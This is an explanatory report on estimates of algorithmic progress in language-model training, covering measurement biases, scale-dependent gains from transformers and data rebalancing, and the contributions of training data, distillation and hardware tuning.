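Tracking is especially sensitive to errors because it keeps only the models with the lowest compute at each level. If someone underestimates a recent model's compute, that model can set the whole trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach the level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of small models. Short gaps between releases make the problem worse. The absurd yearly rate implied by GPT-5 and Grok 4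 is an example, since the two companies may have differed in efficiency all along.

Tuning to benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Developers of recent models have had more opportunity than developers of older ones to train for the tests in use today. Scher's index, for example, includes tasks that involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. At their average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute, so even a small amount of tuning could noticeably affect a rate measured over one or two years.

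The studies also cover different periods and stages of training. The 2012–2023 estimate excludes post-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. The later studies include some of the benefits of post-training, but too little data on post-training compute is public to measure its contribution properly. These later studies also count only training compute, so a model that does better by writing longer answers appears more efficient. The higher recent rates may partly reflect a real acceleration, which Ho considers possible, but these data aren't enough to separate that from the change in what the studies measure.

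### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher distinguishes two meanings of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best available capability that better software brings at a given level of compute. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but they usually have to infer frontier progress from scaling laws.

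Developers catching up to a strong model can use its answers to train a smaller one. They also know that the goal is achievable, and they may know how the leader reached it. Despite these advantages, frontier progress could be larger than catch-up progress if returns to compute diminish sharply at the frontier, because old methods would then need vastly more compute to match a new model.

Scher's estimates of 16- to 60-fold a year are for catch-up, so it would be a mistake to apply them to the growth of the frontier's effective compute. They also depend on which model first reached a given capability level. Some researchers think the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later developers could use much less compute just by matching the efficiency that other leading companies already had.

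Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one, does not seem to explain the whole difference between the estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis. When they included them, the central estimate fell from sixfold a year to about fivefold. This is only a partial test, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. The estimate also depends on how the frontier is defined. It rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best software quality instead of the most capable models.

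### If laboratories differ in software quality

The augmented scaling law assumes that software quality depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would make software equally good at every leading company and university at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports gaps of up to 61-fold between developers, which suggests that the assumption is badly wrong.

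Differences between laboratories would not bias the rate if they were unrelated to how much compute or data each one used. Whitfill expects them to be related, because laboratories decide how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. To isolate the problem, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law to data alone, with no irreducible loss:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

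The new term ε, which the original fit leaves out, is how much better a laboratory's software is than the average for that date. The estimated rate of progress is β_year / β, so any error in β also affects the rate.

Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much data as another in the same year, and its software makes each token count twice as much. Its effective data is 20 times larger, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to the tenfold difference in data. The estimate of β is then 30% too high, because ln 20 / ln 10 is 1.3. A true growth rate of 1.0 a year (2.7-fold) would appear as 0.77 (2.2-fold). If the laboratory with more data instead had software half as good, its effective data would be five times larger, the estimate of β would be 30% too low, and progress would appear to be 4.2-fold a year. The estimate of β_year also shifts, which makes the error larger in both cases.

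Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineers, which would make published rates too low. But a company with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset and have little reason to collect more, which would make the rates too high.

Whitfill estimated the size of the bias with a simulation that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The true rate in the simulation was 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much software quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

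Experiments suggest that the bias could be larger still. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 study found 0.04. If the experimental value is right and β_year stays the same, the study overstates the growth rate by a factor of about nine. Correcting the whole estimate by this factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, so the required compute would fall by only about 10% a year.

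A correction this large is hard to accept. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents are hard to tell apart. The tracking method does not use β, and it still gave halving times of 6 to 15 months on their data. But tracking has its own selection problems, and its growth rate could plausibly be off by a factor of two, as in Whitfill's simulation.

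Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or a statistical design that isolates changes in compute unrelated to software quality. The Rosetta Stone and time-horizon studies remove part of the bias by estimating the effect of compute within individual model families, but their results then depend on two or three families, which may not be typical.

### A case check and a best guess

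The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which gave a rate of two- to fivefold a year, is a useful check because it doesn't rely on a fit to hundreds of models. To convert the newer model's higher MMLU score into a compute-equivalent gain, Ho used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Over the five years between the models, the rate compounds to a gain of roughly 30- to 3,000-fold. The check covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, and it leaves out any compute spent on larger models that may have helped to train the newer one, but it still supports a rate of several-fold a year.

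People at the leading companies have given similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho adds that the answer might change from one day to the next. Scher's overall expectation for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Both are personal judgements based on conflicting evidence, so their intervals don't have the statistical meaning of those in the table. The evidence rules out the possibility that software has barely improved, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is threefold or tenfold a year.

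That difference becomes very large over several years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. Over that period, a threefold yearly gain would total about 700-fold, and a tenfold yearly gain would total close to a million-fold. Ho doubts that network designs and training algorithms changed enough to explain a factor of a million, and suspects that much of the gain came from better data and methods whose gains grow with scale.

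## Gains that grow with the scale of training

Some methods save more compute the larger the training run, which may help explain how a few algorithmic changes could add up to such large gains. A scale-independent gain is the same factor at every amount of training compute, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. A scale-dependent gain changes with the amount of compute. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, a scale-independent gain shifts the line to the left, while a scale-dependent gain changes its slope.

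Suppose that two methods have these capability scores:

Old method: K = 10 × log₁₀(C) − 100

New method: K = 12 × log₁₀(C) − 138

With 10²⁰ FLOP, the old method scores 100 and the new one 102. The old method gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, so it needs 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as much compute to match the new one. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the scores are 150 and 162, and the old method needs 10^1.2, or about 16, times as much. The new method reaches 150 points with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute the old method needs. The two methods score the same at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new method is worse below that point, so researchers who tested it only in runs smaller than this would reject it.

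A single method whose gain grows with scale can look like steady progress from many inventions. Leading developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, and at that rate going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly seven years. If everyone adopted the new method at the start and never improved it, yearly comparisons with the old method would still show the gain rising 38% a year, from 1.6 to 16.

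### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study of language models implied for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced individual components with older or alternative versions. For each variant, they tuned the learning rate and recorded the compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach.

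| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | From after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
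| Normalization formula | From layer normalization to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Between three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains don't simply multiply. Undoing four of the changes together to approximate the original 2017 transformer reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, instead of the predicted 3.55. The total gain over the LSTM at this scale was less than tenfold.

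Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other research. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. They estimated its gain at about twofold, and the combined gain from all the innovations they did not test at less than tenfold. Multiplied together, the known improvements give a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

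### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

To see whether scale could supply the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at many sizes on the same web text: the modern transformer, a "Retro" transformer with four older components, and an LSTM based on the best practice before transformers. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. For each design they took the best losses reached from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law:

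L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

A tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 6.3 and 26.) Extrapolating the curves to the compute typical of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

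The two transformers have almost the same slope (0.089 and 0.093), so the paper treats the component changes made since 2017 as scale-independent. This is an approximation, because if the difference is real, the gain from those changes would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²³ FLOP. Switching the optimizer from SGD to AdamW also had little effect on the slope.

Earlier research is mixed but compatible with this picture. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, and several studies in which changing the architecture or optimizer barely altered the scaling exponent. Most changes seem to have little effect on the exponent, and the transformer is an exception.

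### Rebalancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent change in the paper is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase parameters and tokens about equally.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the resulting gain without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, worked out the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and then calculated the least compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. With 10²³ FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. A model sized by the Chinchilla rule could match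 the Kaplan model's loss with roughly one-seventh of the compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules perform almost equally well, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for two years.

The calculation gives the gain available to a developer who had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers used, so the historical gain is less certain than the calculated one.

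### A total of 3,360-fold

The paper estimates gains up to 2023 along a trend in which the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. This trend reaches only about 10²² FLOP in 2023, well below that year's largest runs. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rebalancing contributes a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts and the small component changes.

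The 3,360-fold figure comes from the latest version of the paper, revised in 2026. The first version gave a total of 21,400-fold, which Forethought and other commentators quote. That total is larger partly because it runs to 2025. For 2023, the first version gave 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes fell only slightly, from 89% to 88%.

The revised total falls short of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain by a factor of about 6.5. Better tokenizers and training data could account for most of that gap. Published estimates put the gain from tokenizers at 1.68-fold and the gain from data at up to threefold, but Gundlach and colleagues considered these estimates too uncertain to include.

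### Innovations that only pay off in large models

A University of Chicago team (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls an innovation compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it brings little benefit, or does harm, at low compute but brings large gains at high compute.

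They tested several innovations in two small versions of GPT-2, the larger of which had about 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary positional encoding and FlashAttention, which they class as compute-independent, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent innovations made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Memory was not a serious constraint for the small models on which its inventors tested it in 2019, but it became one as models grew.

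The disadvantage at small scale disappears in these experiments, but they don't reach the scale at which a large advantage would appear. For evidence of that advantage, Sanderson and colleagues rely on published results. In the original transformer paper, a base model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP translated English into German better than an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 20 times as much compute. A larger transformer translated English into French about as well as a system trained with over 50 times as much compute. The efficiency gain is higher at the larger scale, as expected if gains depend on scale, but the two comparisons involve different languages. In both, the older system also combined several models (an ensemble), which raises its compute.

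Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so any part of the 3.5-fold gain that comes from it is not a saving in training compute. Henry Josephson, a member of the Chicago team, also acknowledges in Epoch AI's newsletter that the classification rests partly on the literature rather than on tests at many scales.

Scale can also make a method less useful. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but did harm at high enough compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that look good in small models but not in large ones.

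### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers with a fixed design that receive more compute each year. In the first version of the paper, their gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

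A fast rate measured against an old baseline is therefore not evidence that this year's method is better than last year's. However, the figure of zero assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies that contradict this, with estimates of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, the gain over the dense transformer would also grow, and scale-dependent changes would account for more than 88% of the total.

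The estimated gain also depends on which model's training compute is held fixed. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a Retro transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM is the one trained with 10²² FLOP, using a Retro transformer to match it would reduce the compute by a factor of only about 220.

### Does progress change the intercept or the slope?

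Scale dependence is also a problem for estimates based on broad capability scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues assume that better software raises the intercept b of the capability line without changing its slope k. In an appendix, they consider the alternative that better software makes the line steeper.

If only b rises, a new method adds the same number of points at every compute budget, but if k rises, it adds more at larger budgets. In the earlier example, the new method adds 2 points at 10²⁰ FLOP and 12 at 10²⁵. A developer whose compute stopped growing would still benefit from a higher k, but only by the gain at its existing budget.

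Researchers would need to compare old and new software at several widely separated compute budgets to tell the two apart. Ho and colleagues did not have enough frontier models for this and left the question open. They estimated slopes for the three LLaMA families, and the newest had the lowest, but each family had so few models that this is only weak evidence against a steeper line.

### Is the measured rate an artefact?

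Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the well-known halving time of eight months is mostly an artefact of the method behind it. Suppose that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled up, Byrnes expects the method to record a further tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms did not improve after the switch.

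A commenter on the essay doubted that the estimate works this way. The 2024 study fitted compute and date together, and its data include many models of different sizes from each year after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. But compute and date are strongly correlated in the data, as the commenter also noted. The fit also uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. If these are too low for transformers, the fit will count some of the benefit of larger training runs as progress over time. Epoch AI's guide also says that statistical estimates of this kind tend to assume that gains do not depend on scale.

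In the revised figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, the transformer and the rebalancing together give a gain of about 1,300-fold, 17 times as much.

| Part of the 3,360-fold gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer, at 2017 compute | 77 | 53% |
| Growth of this gain with compute by 2023, including rebalancing | 17 | 35% |
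| Mixture-of-experts and small component changes | 2.6 | 12% |

On this account, about a third of the total came from using more compute, and over half came from a single invention. The total reflects a real difference in efficiency, since an LSTM would have needed far more compute to match the models of 2023. But it isn't a steady rate of discovery that would have continued without larger training runs. In a similar calculation using the first version's figures, Forethought finds that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to transformers.

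The tracking method also provides evidence against Byrnes's stronger claim. It avoids this problem because an unchanged design always needs the same compute to reach the same level of performance. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tracked the levels of GPT-2 and Gopher, the required compute still halved every six to seven months. Both models are transformers, so the growing advantage over LSTMs can't explain these falls. Rebalancing and better data may explain part of them, and the estimates rest on few models, but they suggest that training kept getting more efficient after the switch to transformers.

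### How far the evidence reaches

The largest weakness of the scaling experiments is that they used far less compute than the models they are meant to explain. Epoch AI notes in its guide that the first version used LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to draw conclusions about models trained with 10²³ FLOP, and that the degree of scale dependence might change over such a range. The estimated total gain is also very sensitive to the difference between the transformer and LSTM scaling exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

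The curves fit the data closely, so the uncertainty in the slopes comes mainly from tuning. Researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues looked for obvious handicaps and found that a single-layer LSTM performed better than a two-layer one at every size they tested. They also found that removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Nobody has tuned an LSTM at the scale of a modern language model, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

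Another objection is that the paper leaves out much of what developers have worked on. Its experiments do not vary the training data, and they measure pretraining loss, so they omit post-training. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed 15 newer techniques from Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the paper did not test, including the Muon optimizer, with an estimated gain of about twofold. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques fall outside the period it covers, which ends in 2023. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means the 88% share should not be applied to progress since then. According to Epoch AI's guide, capabilities rose in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

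Gains from post-training may also depend on scale. A model that almost never succeeds at a task learns little from reinforcement learning on it. Forethought cites studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It thinks the gains probably depend strongly on scale, but no study has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

The historical record is also a poor guide to what researchers would have found if compute had stopped growing. Developers who expected larger training runs had good reason to look for methods that improve with scale and to neglect those that don't. With fixed compute, they might have found more gains that don't depend on scale, in which case removing the scale-dependent part of past gains would understate progress at constant compute. Forethought adds that larger experiments make scale-dependent methods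 easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, but in a small experiment, careful tuning of the LSTM might hide the difference.

Tom Davidson and Josephson disagree about how much compute such discoveries require. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs worldwide are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than independent researchers can usually get. Experiments of that size may be enough to show which methods improve with scale.

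## How much of the gain comes from data, distillation and hardware tuning

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count any gain that extra training compute does not explain as a gain from software. This includes gains from better training data and from distillation, in which large models help train smaller ones. If the estimate compares costs instead of compute, it also includes gains from using chips more efficiently.

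### Data against model design

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment that separates the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that had received enough votes on Reddit. The newest pair combined the open model OLMo 2's recipe with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful text. Patel and Han looked for the best model size at each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

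Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because pretraining loss would not have allowed a fair comparison between collections of training data. A model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data, so any fixed test text would favour some collections over others. Testing each model on held-out text from its own collection would also be unfair, because some collections are easier to predict.

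At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and changing the model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. The gains overlap, so changing both together cut compute by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, rather than the 44 that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han call the two effects mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But the compute savings would multiply only if scores also rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

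The result also depends on the benchmarks, and different data would do better on a coding benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because that material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions.

Scale is a larger limitation. The experiment's biggest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Low-quality text harms small models more than large ones because small models have little capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Many improvements in model design keep large runs stable or within the chips' memory, and these help little in small runs. Data's share at the frontier could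 therefore be well below two-thirds. But the experiment leaves out post-training, text written by experts and text written by other models, all of which might raise data's share.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had proposed almost the same experiment a year earlier and predicted that the datasets would matter most. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. Qwen3 was also trained on more tokens, and therefore with more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge attributes the improvement mostly to how closely the training data matches the tests. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions.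 Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test this.

Spending on training data fits this account. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. The money pays doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and answers, and also pays for copies of popular websites where models practise tasks. Millidge acknowledges offering no detailed evidence, and thinks algorithms have begun to contribute more since reinforcement learning started to work well.

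Comparing existing models rarely settles how much of a gain comes from data. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to match them on a commonsense test. The commenter saw no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain this. Byrnes replied that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books, though better settings or unpublished techniques could also be the cause. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia both trained on the Pile, which did poorly in Patel and Han's experiment, and this makes the data explanation more likely.

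The best-known historical estimate is that required compute halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Better data probably explain less of this gain than of the gains in later estimates based on benchmarks. The earlier estimate measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes argues that improved training data reduce that loss only slightly.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Some of the best training data come from other models. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only which token came next. A student also learns what probability the teacher gave to every alternative, by minimising this loss:

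L = −Σ tᵢ × ln(sᵢ)

Here tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a missing word after "the beginning of a beautiful". The language model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world". The student learns about all of these words from one sentence, so it learns more from each example than it would from the correct word alone.

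Synthetic data transfers knowledge less directly. One model generates exercises, explanations or worked solutions, and another trains on the text. The first model may be larger than the second, or it may be the same model given more inference time.

DistilBERT, an early model distilled from BERT, shows how large the apparent gain from distillation can be. It has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tasks, compared with 79.5 for BERT. According to Epoch AI, it needed only about 3% of BERT's training compute, which suggests a more than 30-fold efficiency gain. This is too high even if BERT's own training is left out of the total, because an ordinary model could have reached 77.0 with less compute than BERT used. Adding BERT's training brings the total to at least 1.03 times BERT's compute, for a slightly weaker model. DistilBERT also inherited some of BERT's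 training directly, since Sanh and colleagues copied its starting weights from every second layer of BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the score fell by 3.7 points.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full cost. With the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token for training and two for running a model, it is:

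C_total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose that a student with one billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, with a teacher of ten billion parameters that trained on 200 billion. Suppose also that ordinary training would need 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the student. The apparent gain then depends on which terms go into the count:

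| Compute counted | Total (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6 × 10²⁰ | 5 |
| Also running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| Also training the teacher | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.2 |

Published estimates of training compute usually include only the first term. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. When the teacher's training counts toward total compute, the best possible student always has a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same total. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. These findings are about loss, so they don't show whether generating synthetic exercises for particular skills is a good use of compute.

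Which terms to count depends on what the estimate is for. A small company that can use an existing teacher model pays for the first two terms at most, so a low figure is realistic for the cost of catching up. But an estimate of how efficiently the whole field turns compute into capability should also include the teacher's training, divided among all the students and other uses it serves.

Distillation also does much less to extend the frontier. Anson Ho explains in his guide for Epoch AI that if developers have trained models only up to 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce those models' capabilities with less compute but does not make another run of 10²⁵ FLOP more capable, because that run has no better teacher to learn from. In the law fitted by Busbridge and colleagues, the student's loss similarly approaches the teacher's as the student and its training data grow, though some of their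 students ended up with a lower loss than their teachers. Synthetic data can also help train a model more capable than the one that produced them, if something else checks their quality. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which improved by playing Go against itself, while the rules of the game determined which moves had led to a win.

Distillation can look like steady progress even if the method never changes. In another exchange under Byrnes's essay, a commenter objected that distillation should bring only a single saving, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a newer, stronger teacher produces a better student of the same size, so the student needed to reach a given score keeps getting smaller. The commenter accepted this for students of fixed size. If the teachers improve because they are trained with more compute, a measure that leaves out the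 teachers' compute will count growth in frontier compute as better software in small models.

### Getting more out of the chips

Hardware tuning makes training faster or cheaper on a given set of chips. Engineers can raise utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. They can also use quantization, which represents numbers with fewer bits so that suitable chips can process them faster, or write better attention kernels (the low-level programs that compare tokens with one another), such as FlashAttention. None of these methods has to reduce the number of operations, so they should not count towards a compute-equivalent gain.

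These savings are limited. Raising utilization from 40% to even 100% would make a run only 2.5 times as fast, and quantization can't go below one bit per number. A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. If attention takes a fifth of the training time, making it three times as fast speeds up the whole run by only about 15%. Byrnes thinks tuning could make a careless early implementation perhaps 20 times as efficient on fixed hardware, but could not produce such gains every few years.

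Utilization in large training runs has changed little. A commenter on the essay lists 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure on the list is 55%. Larger clusters spend more time moving data between chips, so engineers have to work hard to keep utilization from falling.

Gains from hardware tuning are easy to count twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and communication delays reduce utilization from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60%, making the new cluster 1.5 times as fast. The company now has twice as much usable compute as it did before the expansion, but multiplying the doubling of chips by the engineers' 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase. Gains from quantization can also be counted twice when a new chip is faster at low precision, because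 the chip's advertised peak speed may already include them.

### Amodei's fourfold estimate

Double counting is central to Byrnes's objection to Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. Amodei wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that give the same performance for less money. Many are small, about 1.2-fold, some are around twofold, and very occasionally one is about tenfold. Amodei cited a rate of 1.68-fold a year from work his team published in 2020 and thought it had probably risen since. The 1.68-fold rate matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition.

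A fourfold gain every year for seven years would total about 16,000-fold. Byrnes finds even 3,000-fold implausible for the period since developers adopted the Transformer. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He suspects that much of Amodei's figure is hardware tuning that is also counted in the growth of compute, though he notes that he has no experience training language models and Amodei has a great deal.

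Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that earlier rates could have been much lower. If the yearly gain had risen smoothly from 1.68-fold in 2020 to fourfold in 2025, the total over those five years would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant fourfold rate. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up so much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. One commenter suggested that the growing number of researchers could explain the speedup. Byrnes also argues that three of Amodei's "very large" multipliers alone would produce a thousandfold gain.

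Other commenters had assumed that compute multipliers include better data, some of which comes from filtering algorithms, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests a different meaning. The passage does suggest a broad measure, because Amodei says that new hardware has the same effect and that the 1.68-fold rate leaves out "efficiency and hardware". If the fourfold rate includes both, it is not an estimate of algorithmic progress, and multiplying it by the growth in training compute would count some of the hardware improvement twice. The fourfold rate therefore gives little independent support to the similar rates from published models.

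### GPT-2 for 73 dollars

A small public project shows what goes into one large cost saving. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) trained a model that outscored GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 benchmarks. Training took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

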